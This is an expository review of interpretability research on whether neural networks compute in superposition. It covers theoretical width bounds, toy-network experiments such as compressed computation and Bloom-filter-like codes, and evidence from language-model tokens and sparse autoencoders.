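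A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate any logical circuit with *m* features per layer, as long as few are present at a time. The network is twice as deep as the circuit and computes the correct output on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so this is the least secure of the results. There is also little evidence that real networks correct errors this way. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, a finding that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output.

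The required width also depends on which errors are tolerable. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for a single layer that computes logical functions of randomly encoded features. The first requires a high probability that all outputs are correct. The second requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, which can take more dimensions. Because many outputs depend on the same features, one unlucky event can cause many errors at once. Such events barely change the probability that all outputs are correct, but they raise the expected number of errors.

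Hänni and colleagues also prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, every pairwise AND can be read from it. The readout adds the activations of neurons on which A and B have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. Being able to read an AND from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. Training doesn't always find the sparse design. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on the all-pairs task learned a dense circuit instead.

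### A lower bound from counting

These constructions show that a small number of neurons is enough for certain tasks. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons needed. They consider one architecture whose weights determine which task it performs. In their main family of tasks, the network has to compute an arbitrary ordered list of *m*′ two-input ANDs.

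The argument counts the different tasks that one architecture must be able to perform. Performing *N* tasks requires at least *N* different settings of the weights, and specifying one of *N* settings takes log₂*N* bits. For any fixed *m*′ pairs of inputs, the ANDs can appear at the output in *m*′! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to *m*′), and each order is a different task. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, which grows in proportion to *m*′ log *m*′. This minimum is 2.6 bits for three ANDs and about 118,000 bits for 10,000.

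Adler and Shavit make this precise by treating the network as a code. A sender represents a message as a task and transmits weights that perform it. The receiver runs the network on every input to identify the task and recover the message. If the weights for most tasks could be described briefly, this procedure would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on *m*′ inputs, each of which has exactly one of the chosen pairs present, and allow it to be wrong on any fixed fraction of them below half. They then choose a large set of tasks that differ on so many of these inputs that the receiver can still tell them apart. The choice of test inputs matters because, if the list contains only a few of the possible pairs, most inputs with two features present make every AND zero, so a network that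 always outputs zero would usually be right.

The bound is on bits, so converting it to a number of neurons requires a further assumption. If a network has a constant number of square weight matrices and each weight holds a constant number of bits, then *n* neurons provide about *n*² bits. The network then needs about *m*′ log *m*′ parameters and √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons. Equivalently, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. With constants set to one, the limit for 1,000 neurons is around 100,000 features, which is far more than one per neuron but far fewer than the exponential number a layer can store.

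Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for networks that only have to rearrange their input features. Rearranging needs no nonlinearity, at least when every feature has its own channel, so the bound comes from the need to specify which input goes where rather than from a shortage of ReLUs. A network has to hold this information whether or not its features overlap, so the bound also applies to networks of single-purpose neurons.

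They also show that sharing neurons can come close to the limit. Their construction computes any list of *m*′ ANDs exactly with about √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons and *m*′ log²*m*′ parameters. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, it gives each AND a random code over the neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to that code, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU detect whether both are active. Inputs that appear in many ANDs each get one code that all their ANDs reuse, much as in the design by Hänni and colleagues. Later steps average out the interference and set small values to zero.

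*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links this construction's near-quadratic capacity to its use of a threshold after every stage. Shi and colleagues caution that the difference between exact and approximate readout can't alone explain why the published widths differ, because a threshold makes an approximate answer exact if its error is below one half.

The construction depends heavily on sparse inputs. The basic version allows only two features to be present at once, and allowing *v* multiplies the number of neurons needed by about *v* · 2^*v* · log *m*. For ten features, this is a factor of more than 10,000 before the logarithm. Adler and Shavit also report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if one layer could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs with noticeably fewer neurons than ANDs and no limit on how many inputs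 are present. The conjecture is a standard assumption about how hard it is to find two perpendicular vectors in a long list.

### Why the two results are compatible

Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs network seems at first to need fewer neurons than the lower bound allows. For 1,000 inputs in superposition, it computes 499,500 ANDs with about √1,000, or 32, neurons if constants and logarithms are set to one. The lower bound formula, √(*m*′ log *m*′), gives about 3,100 neurons for that many ANDs.

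The formula applies to a family of tasks, and Adler and Shavit state that their theorem gives no lower bound for any particular function. Computing the AND of every pair in the standard order is a single task with nothing to choose, so by the counting argument it requires zero bits. Shi and colleagues give the same explanation and add that a fair comparison would also have to count the resources used to encode the inputs and read the outputs.

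Those resources matter when a later layer needs specific ANDs from the all-pairs network, such as 10,000 of them in a specific order. The first layer's shared neurons are the same for every selection, so the readout weights in the second layer have to encode which pairs to use.

Hänni and colleagues' widths for arbitrary circuits do are above the lower bound. By their count, a circuit layer with 10,000 features needs about 464 neurons (10,000^(2/3)), and the lower bound for 10,000 arbitrary ANDs is about 365.

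Adler and Shavit argue that their bound also limits how far anyone can compress a model, whether by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller model to imitate it. This holds if the compressed model must still be able to do any task in the family. But a trained language model is one particular function, and its computations may have regularities that allow a much shorter description. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the proof by showing that differently shuffled training texts lead to sufficiently different models, but they don't attempt this.

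### Small networks inside a larger one

An AND is about the smallest computation a network could perform. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research generalise the idea from logic gates to whole neural networks. They combine many small networks that do unrelated tasks into one large network, provided only a few of the tasks are active on any input.

Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. Several randomly chosen neurons in the large network represent each small-network neuron, and the large network averages them to recover that neuron's value. If another active small network disturbs one of these neurons, most of the others are still correct. With *T* small networks of *n* parameters each, and *k* active at once, the large network needs about *kTn* parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

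The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on the large network's parameter count, not its neuron count. Suppose the large network has 4,000 neurons per layer and a stream of 1,000 channels, and each small network has ten neurons per layer and ten channels. If every small network had its own neurons, at most 400 would fit. With the shared design, if five are active at a time, about 4,000 × 1,000/(5 × 10 × 10), or 8,000, would fit, again with constants and logarithms set to one.

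*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) found that the original work miscalculated how errors spread through several layers, and that the errors in that design grow out of control. In the revised construction, each small network uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. The main source of error is signals leaking from active circuits into circuits that should be inactive. Linsefors expects almost any method of computing in superposition over several layers to have roughly this property. If so, even heavily shared neurons would each serve only a small fraction of the circuits.

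The upper limit doesn't depend on the faulty calculation. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that each operation takes some number of bits to specify, and the large network's weights have to store the bits for every operation. They summarise this by saying there is no superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network can't implement more unrelated operations than it has parameters.

### What sharing saves for 10,000 ANDs

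Suppose a layer must compute 10,000 arbitrary ANDs of 1,000 inputs. The single-purpose design uses 10,000 neurons, each with two nonzero input weights, for a total of 20,000 weights. These weights can all equal 1, so only their positions carry information. Identifying one of 1,000 inputs takes about ten bits, so specifying all 20,000 positions takes about 200,000 bits.

The table compares this design with Adler and Shavit's lower bound and their construction. The last two columns give only orders of magnitude, with all constants set to one and about one bit assumed per weight.

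| | One neuron per AND | Lower bound | Shared construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 365 | 1,300 |
| Entries in the weight matrix, including zeros | 10 million | 130,000 | 1.8 million |
| Nonzero input weights | 20,000 | at most 130,000 | at most 1.8 million |
| Bits needed to specify the weights | 200,000 | 130,000 | 1.8 million |

Sharing neurons clearly reduces the width needed. It also reduces the number of matrix entries if the single-purpose design has to store all its zeros. But of the two actual designs, the single-purpose one has far fewer nonzero weights, and it would need fewer multiplications on hardware that could skip zeros without overhead.

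The single-purpose design in the last row uses 200,000 bits, which is within about 6 per cent of the minimum. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying an ordered list of 10,000 different pairs takes about 189,000 bits, and any design that can perform every such list needs at least that many. The row's lower figure, 130,000 bits, comes from a formula with its constants removed, so it doesn't show that sharing could reduce the information that far. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the minimum falls to about 71,000 bits, but a single-purpose design can then also use a shorter description because it can list its neurons in any order.

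The comparison also depends on the number of bits per weight. If a shared network could use all 16 bits of every weight, the bound of 130,000 bits would allow as few as about 8,300 weights and 91 neurons. The network would have fewer parameters, but they would hold the same amount of information.

The single-purpose count leaves out the resources needed to pass the results to the next layer. If each of the 10,000 ANDs has its own channel, the next layer needs 10,000 input channels. If the neurons instead write their results into a narrower shared stream, each neuron needs several output weights, and the results interfere with each other in that stream. Single-purpose neurons use few nonzero weights only if both their input and output connections are sparse.

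So for arbitrary lists of ANDs, sharing neurons reduces the number of neurons and dense matrix entries needed, but not the amount of information. Adler and Shavit write that the number of features in large models makes single-purpose representations infeasible without a significantly larger model. Their results support this if size means the number of neurons, but not if it means the number of nonzero weights.

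On a regular task such as all-pairs, sharing can reduce the number of input weights but still need more weights in total once later neurons use the ANDs. With 10,000 inputs, and the 40,000 neurons and connection probability of 1/20 from the earlier example, the shared design has 20 million nonzero input weights, while one neuron for each of the roughly 50 million pairs would have 100 million. But a later neuron has to read about 100 shared neurons to use a single AND. If the network uses one million of the ANDs, each in a different later neuron, the shared design needs about 120 million weights in total. A single-purpose network that computes only those million ANDs needs three million, two into each neuron and one out. Sharing can use fewer nonzero weights when each later neuron reads a sum of tens of thousands of ANDs, but then the errors in the individual readings also add up.

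## Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

Hänni and colleagues proved that a network with suitable weights can compute more functions than it has neurons. They did not show whether training finds such weights. In 2025 a small trained network seemed to be an example, but the result had another explanation. Researchers have since found better examples, and in the clearest one the outcome depends on how the loss counts errors.

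### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the disputed network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into parts with separate functions. The network has one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons and is trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, a task known as compressed computation. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1.

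The simplest single-purpose solution gives each of the 50 neurons one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. An ignored input adds no error when it is negative, because the right answer is then zero. When it is positive, its squared error is *x*². The squared error of an ignored input therefore averages 1/6 over all values between −1 and 1. The other 50 inputs are handled perfectly, so the average loss per present input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, about 0.06, and responded in much the same way to all 100 inputs, so its neurons seemed to be computing in superposition.

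There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. The outputs are a linear readout of 50 neurons, so a limit like the one on linear toy networks applies. If only one input is present at a time, with value 1, the total squared error over the 100 possible inputs is at least 100 − 50 = 50. A network that gives each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignores the other 50 has an error of exactly 50, so on these inputs shared neurons can match single-purpose ones but can't beat them.

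The ReLU version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network avoided this limit because it applied a ReLU to its outputs. In compressed computation, the ReLU acts only in the hidden layer, so nothing corrects the outputs afterwards.

### The mixing term

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traces the low loss to a side effect of the architecture. In the original network, each input has its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and write to it, and a residual connection carries the inputs past them to the output. The target is *x* + ReLU(*x*), so the residual connection should supply *x* and the neurons ReLU(*x*).

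But random directions in 1,000 dimensions aren't exactly perpendicular. Their dot products are typically about 0.03 in size, so the residual connection adds or subtracts about 3 per cent of each input at every other output. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this. What they actually have to produce is

ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where *M* is the mixing matrix. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of input *j* that belongs in output *i*.

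An extra task can, surprisingly, lower the loss, as a case with two inputs and one neuron shows. Suppose one input is present at a time, with value 1 or −1, which makes four cases. Without mixing, a neuron used for only one input has a total squared error of 1. A neuron that reads both inputs and sends half of the result to each output also has a total of 1, because both outputs are off by ½ in each of the two cases with a positive input.

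If the target also adds a fraction ε of each input to the other output, the target for a positive first input becomes (1, ε), so the shared neuron's response on the second output is partly right. The neuron's lowest total error is then (1 − ε)² + 2ε², where the second term comes from negative inputs, for which the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.1 the total is 0.83. The total falls roughly linearly with ε at first and reaches its minimum at ε = 1/3.

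Bhagat and colleagues saw this pattern in the trained network. The loss fell almost linearly as they increased the mixing from zero, then rose again when the mixing was large. Without mixing, the network did no better than if it had ignored half of the inputs. A random matrix had much the same effect as the original, so the effect didn't depend on the particular directions that Braun and colleagues had chosen.

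The mixing might only have helped training find a good solution to the ReLU task. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The loss immediately rose back to the baseline or above. They also found that the neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where the mixing matrix has its largest eigenvalues. A network whose weights they calculated from the mixing matrix alone also beat the earlier baselines, but it didn't match the trained network, so their explanation of the mechanism is incomplete.

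Each neuron in this network does respond to many inputs. But the neurons' advantage over single-purpose neurons comes from approximating a linear mixture, and we can't infer from it how many ReLUs 50 neurons can compute.

### Changing the penalty for errors

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, returned to the task with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026). They removed the residual connection, which sets the mixing matrix to zero. Each of the 100 inputs was present 2 per cent of the time, so on average two were present at once.

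Under squared error, training still produced the half-and-half solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the square of each error with its fourth power, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. To measure how even the errors were, they divided the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the even solution does not require an exponent of exactly 4. Under the fourth-power loss, ignoring half of the inputs gives a loss 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the ignored outputs only reduces this to 26 times.

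A higher exponent in the loss penalizes one large error more than many small ones. With two inputs, one neuron and no mixing, the dedicated neuron makes a single error of 1, so its loss is 1 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. The shared neuron makes four errors of ½, so its total loss is 1 with squared errors but only ¼ with fourth powers.

The same trade happens with 100 inputs. When one input is present alone, the trained network outputs about 0.81 of the correct value. The limit on linear readouts implies that an input of 1 also causes false signals on the other 99 outputs, with a combined squared error of at least 0.66. Adding the shortfall on the correct output brings the total to at least 0.69, which is more than a third worse than the half-and-half solution's average of 0.50. But if the false signals were spread evenly, each would be only about 0.08 and would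 add about 0.00004 to the fourth-power error, while an input that the network ignores adds 1.

The per-feature errors that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot make sharing look better than this, because they cover only the cases where the feature is positive and leave out false signals on absent features.

On this task, therefore, whether single-purpose neurons perform worse than superposition depends on how we penalise errors. With 50 neurons, they do no worse under squared error but much worse under the fourth power. Neither penalty is right in general, because the harm from many small false signals depends on the next layer. They are harmless if it filters out everything below a threshold, but a problem if it adds up hundreds of outputs.

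*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives evidence that the loss matters, using 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features. One measure is how many features can be present at once before a linear rule can no longer detect some feature. Among networks with twice as many features as neurons, those trained on the fourth power of the error could handle four features at once with 50 neurons and ten with 400. Those trained on squared error could handle one at most, because some features had hardly any weight.

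Untrained networks with random weights did nearly as well on this measure as those trained on the fourth power. The untrained networks could handle three features with 50 neurons and eight with 400, and the relative advantage of training shrank as width increased. The measure describes the worst feature in each network, so typical features may do better. Still, much of the capacity to share neurons seems to come from having many overlapping directions of similar length, which random weights already provide.

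### How the shared network works

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could describe the trained network's mechanism quite fully. Most of the weights from inputs to neurons are close to −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. An input's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords.

A positive input activates the neurons in its codeword, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output weights recover the input from this pattern, and they are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing a linear map when no exact inverse exists. Because any two codewords have few neurons in common, the output weights recover each feature from mostly the same neurons that encode it.

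To confirm that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produces onto the neurons of another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, and the strongest output was always the one for the second input. So the network identifies a feature mainly from which neurons are active, and less from exactly how active they are.

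They then tried to rebuild the network from its codewords, replacing all the weights with three numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. This network has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. The particular codewords hardly matter, as long as their overlaps are small and even. Artificial codewords of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, gave 1.12 times the trained loss, while random ones gave 1.90 times.

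The remaining difference comes from variation in the individual weights and from small departures from the pseudoinverse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two-thirds of the variation in the weights, but the rest is unexplained.

Sparse weights could probably express most of this solution. Only about 11 per cent of the input weights are large. When a single positive input is present, the ReLU turns the results of the small negative weights into zero, so exact zeros would give the same activations. The pseudoinverse also has many small entries, and removing those would add some error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't test a version with exact zeros, so the size of this error is unknown.

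### A dense solution for pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on the task that Hänni and colleagues analysed, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. His standard network has 1,000 neurons and 100 yes-or-no inputs, exactly three of which are present at a time. A linear readout must produce all 4,950 ANDs from the neurons. Most pairs have neither input present, so he weighted the loss to make the cases with zero, one and two inputs present count equally.

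The sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a few random inputs. Newgas found that training instead connects every neuron to every input. Each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which value.

For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, group C has the negative weight for both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. If we set the bias to 0.05 and ignore all other inputs, the activations are:

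| Inputs present | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. The other inputs disturb the individual neurons, but the readout averages over each group, so most of the disturbance cancels. Combining the four groups differently gives any other logical function of the two inputs.

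Density helps because it gives the readout more neurons to average over. If each neuron read one input in 20, only two or three of the 1,000 neurons would read both members of a given pair. In the dense solution, all 1,000 contribute to every AND. Newgas estimates that the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the dense solution, but only to about the square root of that number in the sparse one. The dense solution becomes less attractive as more inputs are present, because its error variance grows with the square of their number. His derivation uses several unproved approximations, but the experiments show a limit of this kind. With ten or more inputs present, training often found cruder solutions, such as an output proportional to the sum of the two inputs.

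Newgas also trained networks with enough neurons to give every AND its own neuron, but these networks still used the dense solution. This is partly because of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which according to Newgas favours spreading a computation over many neurons. So we can't conclude from shared neurons that neurons were scarce. The same is true of the accidental sharing in networks that have room for every feature.

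This solution can't have sparse weights, because its accuracy comes from using every neuron for every pair. Hänni and colleagues give a sparse solution to the same task, but it would probably be less accurate at this width. Newgas deliberately gave his network a huge readout with no limit on its weights, so neurons were the only scarce resource. Training finds the dense solution under that condition, but limiting the number of nonzero weights might well change the result.

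A similar pattern appeared when he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Using exactly two weight values improves the loss by only a constant factor, and he doubts that networks would do this outside toy models.

### Codes that resemble a Bloom filter

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) chose a task closer to what a language model does at its output. The network receives a mixture of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, with each vector scaled by a random positive number. It has to divide the probability equally among these tokens and give almost none to the others. The loss measures the mismatch between the network's output distribution and this target distribution, much as in language-model training.

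A Bloom filter records a set compactly in a row of bits. Each possible item has a random selection of positions in the row, and adding an item switches its positions on. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. Members always pass this test, but a non-member also passes if the members' positions happen to cover all of its own.

Gibson's trained network works in much the same way. Each token has large weights to its own random-looking set of neurons, and the output weights use the same sets. A neuron that several tokens share receives a stronger input, but the hidden layer evens out these differences, so a neuron is on if it belongs to at least one of the tokens. A token's score depends on how many of its neurons are on.

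The network also made the mistakes this mechanism predicts. When the input tokens covered all the neurons of another token, that token received roughly an equal share of the probability. A token with one neuron uncovered received much less. Gibson considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for how evenly the network divides the probability.

These errors are large but rare, whereas the network trained on the fourth power makes small errors all the time. Keeping errors rare can require very little width. By the standard formula for Bloom filters, a filter that stores a set of ten tokens in 200 positions wrongly accepts a token outside the set about once in 15,000 cases. With 400 positions, the rate falls to about one in 220 million.

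The idealised version of this mechanism works well with sparse weights, because each token needs weights only to its own positions. With 200 positions and ten tokens, the best setting uses about 14 weights out of 200 for each token.

### Recognising names with six neurons or two

A forum post, *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, shows how easy it is to mistake an efficient encoding for superposition. Its network takes a first name and a last name and computes whether together they name one of eight famous athletes. A network with single-purpose neurons would use eight, one for each athlete.

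The first handcrafted network uses six neurons to recognize eight athletes. Each neuron covers four athletes and fires when it receives one of their first names together with one of their last names. Each athlete's full name, such as "Peyton Manning", activates three neurons, and the network answers "famous" only if at least three fire. "Peyton Ruth", which combines two athletes' names, activates only two, so the network doesn't answer "famous". The number of neurons grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 people.

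A trained network with six neurons used this method only in part. A couple of its neurons increased the output for famous people's names, as expected, while others worked in pairs to reduce the output for mismatched names. For each pair of neurons, every first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score, so the two cancel for a famous person. Any other combination leaves a nonzero sum. One neuron detects positive sums and the other detects negative ones.

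Two such neurons can recognise any number of people, provided that no name appears in more than one pair. The network computes only one function, whether a single sum is zero, though it may look like a case of extreme superposition. A later layer can't determine from the result which athlete was recognised. If the task required that, the first method would have an advantage, because its pattern of active neurons identifies the person. So the number of facts a network has memorised per neuron is a poor measure of computation in superposition.

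The two-neuron solution also depends on precise weights. Randomly changing all the weights by about 10 per cent reduced its accuracy, although further training restored it. The weights can't be sparse in the usual sense, because both neurons need a weight for practically every name. But with only two neurons, the total number of weights is still small.

### Fewer neurons, more weights

These tasks are small enough that the weights of each design can be counted. The table shows the counts without biases, assuming that every input has its own channel. The single-purpose designs have one neuron per function, or one per person in the names task, and compute everything exactly. The counts for the names task are for the two handcrafted designs extended to 64 people.

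| Task and shared design | Neurons, shared | Nonzero weights, shared | Neurons, single-purpose | Nonzero weights, single-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs, codewords | 50 | 10,000, or about 1,100 if small weights became zero | 100 | 200 |
| 4,950 ANDs, dense solution | 1,000 | about 5 million | 4,950 | about 15,000 |
| 64 names, voting neurons | 12 | 780 | 64 | 192 |
| 64 names, cancelling scores | 2 | 258 | 64 | 192 |

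In every row, sharing uses fewer neurons but more nonzero weights. The counts for arbitrary lists of ANDs show the same pattern, for a similar reason. A shared neuron is ambiguous on its own, so each function has to use several neurons, and every extra neuron requires extra connections.

The comparison changes if the inputs don't have their own channels. In the original compressed-computation network, each input is spread over 1,000 dimensions, and every neuron has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. Fifty shared neurons have 100,000 weights, while 100 single-purpose neurons would have 200,000. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained this version and found the same codeword solution. As with the lists of ANDs, the saving depends on sparse input and output connections.

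### From one-layer tasks to language models

The experiments with codewords and Bloom filters show that ordinary training can produce networks that compute in superposition, at least in one layer. Before these experiments, it was reasonable to argue that such networks had only been built by hand.

There is little evidence beyond this scale. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons that also treated its inputs evenly, but they didn't check whether it used the same mechanism. They leave open whether shared computation arises in networks with several layers, where errors can accumulate. The inputs in their task are also independent and equally important, unlike real features.

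It is also unclear which penalty best describes a language model. Its loss depends on the probabilities of the next token, so an error inside a layer matters only if it changes those probabilities. The loss does not directly penalize either the square or the fourth power of each neuron's error. Gibson's task has a more realistic loss, but Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters and claims only that it would now be less surprising if they did.

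Some direct evidence suggests that the geometry of small trained networks differs from that of language models. The networks trained on the fourth power in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* spread their interference more evenly than random directions do. The same paper measured 40 sets of directions from released language models, most of them dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders, and all 40 spread interference less evenly than random directions do.

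The mixing term is perhaps the best reason for caution, because an overlap of about 3 per cent between directions was enough to make a network look as if it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues were able to detect this because they knew the target functions, could calculate what 50 single-purpose neurons would achieve, and could set the mixing to zero. In a language model, nobody knows the full list of functions that a layer should compute, so there is no comparable baseline.

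## How much do language models depend on superposition?

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, but we know some of them from its vocabulary. Every model has a fixed set of tokens and must score each one to predict the next token. Tokens are therefore the simplest place to test the premise that features outnumber dimensions, because we can count tokens without a method for finding features.

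### More tokens than channels

A model computes each token's score, or logit, as the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's direction, which is a row of a matrix. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions could avoid overlapping only if most tokens had a row of zeros. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) and found no rows of zeros.

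Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the average squared dot product between two different directions is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)), which is close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. With 50,000 token directions in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.001, which corresponds to a dot product of about 0.03.

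Tokens are an easy case for sharing, because only one token occupies each position in a text. The worst errors in the toy models came from features that occur together, and those errors can't arise at the input.

Overlap between tokens isn't always interference. "Monday" and "Tuesday" follow many of the same words, so a model benefits from giving them similar directions. We could describe most tokens as combinations of attributes such as language, part of speech and capitalisation. If a model used fewer of these attributes than it has dimensions, each attribute could have a direction perpendicular to the others, and the token directions would still overlap. So the vocabulary argument proves that tokens share dimensions, but tokens may not be the features that the rest of the model computes with.

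### Does overlap explain why wider models are better?

As language models get larger, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu and colleagues propose that overlap between features is an important reason. They started from the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues, gave the features different frequencies, and controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. A reversed version pulled the length of every feature's direction towards 1, and the network represented all the features with overlap.

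Without superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out, so it depends on how common those features are. In language, a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. On that assumption, the 49,000 rarest of 50,000 tokens make up about 34 per cent of a text, and a model with 1,000 dimensions and no superposition would leave out all of them. Doubling its width would only reduce the omitted share to 28 per cent.

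With superposition, the loss comes mostly from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between directions. These overlaps are about 1/*m*, where *m* is the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. In toy networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/*m*ᵃ and found *a* between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. The rule fails when frequencies fall steeply enough with rank, but token frequencies are well within the range where it holds. At equal width, the toy networks with more superposition also had lower losses.

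Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on the four families of open models, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They modelled the loss on each of four datasets as a term proportional to 1/*m*ᵃ plus a constant for the loss that extra width can't remove. The best fit was *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. They derived a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

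These values are close to 1, but wider models in these families also tend to be deeper and have more parameters, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth should fall at a similar rate in models with typical proportions, but they don't know the formula for that loss. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/*m* law without superposition. It treats a network as many noisy copies of the same computation whose errors average out. Liu and colleagues think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

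The overlaps between token directions don't establish how much language models depend on superposition. In the open models, the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/*m*, although the data were too noisy for a good fit. But randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, which is nearly the geometric minimum. The measurement therefore shows that token directions are spread fairly evenly, which we would expect under many theories. Shi and colleagues add that it covers only the output matrix, so it can't identify what limits the loss in earlier layers.

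The toy experiment compares networks of the same width with and without sharing, which is the right test of whether performance depends on it. There is no such comparison for the language models, because they all share directions. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They cite as possible support nGPT, a transformer that keeps all its weight rows and hidden states at a fixed length and trains faster than usual. But fixing the length of the hidden states could help for reasons unrelated to superposition.

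### How many features does a model have?

Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to find and count features other than tokens. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have many more entries than the model has channels, and many of those entries have a recognisable meaning. This suggests that models represent more features than they have dimensions, but the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance, so that size is not a measured count of the model's features.

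In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 channels. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 entries, so counting each entry as a feature would give anywhere from one to 128 features per channel.

To test whether the larger dictionaries find new features or only divide the old ones more finely, they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the model's activations. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information already there, and were useful only as replacements for similar entries in the smaller dictionary.

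Some of the replacement entries combined several simpler ones. Training encourages this because it penalises an autoencoder for using many entries at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with two of its six entries, "blue" and "square", while a larger one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time. To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

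Counting combinations as separate features can greatly inflate the total. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a list of the individual colours and shapes has 200 entries, while a list of every colour-shape pair has 10,000. Only the first list would fit into 768 channels without overlap, although both describe the same objects. The larger dictionaries also captured information that the smaller ones lacked, so their extra entries aren't all artefacts of this kind. But we can't tell from a dictionary's size how many dimensions its features need.

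*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the activations of a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry the same information without interference. If most features are rarely active, this number can be far smaller than the number of interpretable features. In the paper's illustration, a network with 1,000 interpretable features needs only 50 interference-free dimensions. By this measure, a model could have many more features than neurons and still have enough neurons to carry its information without interference.

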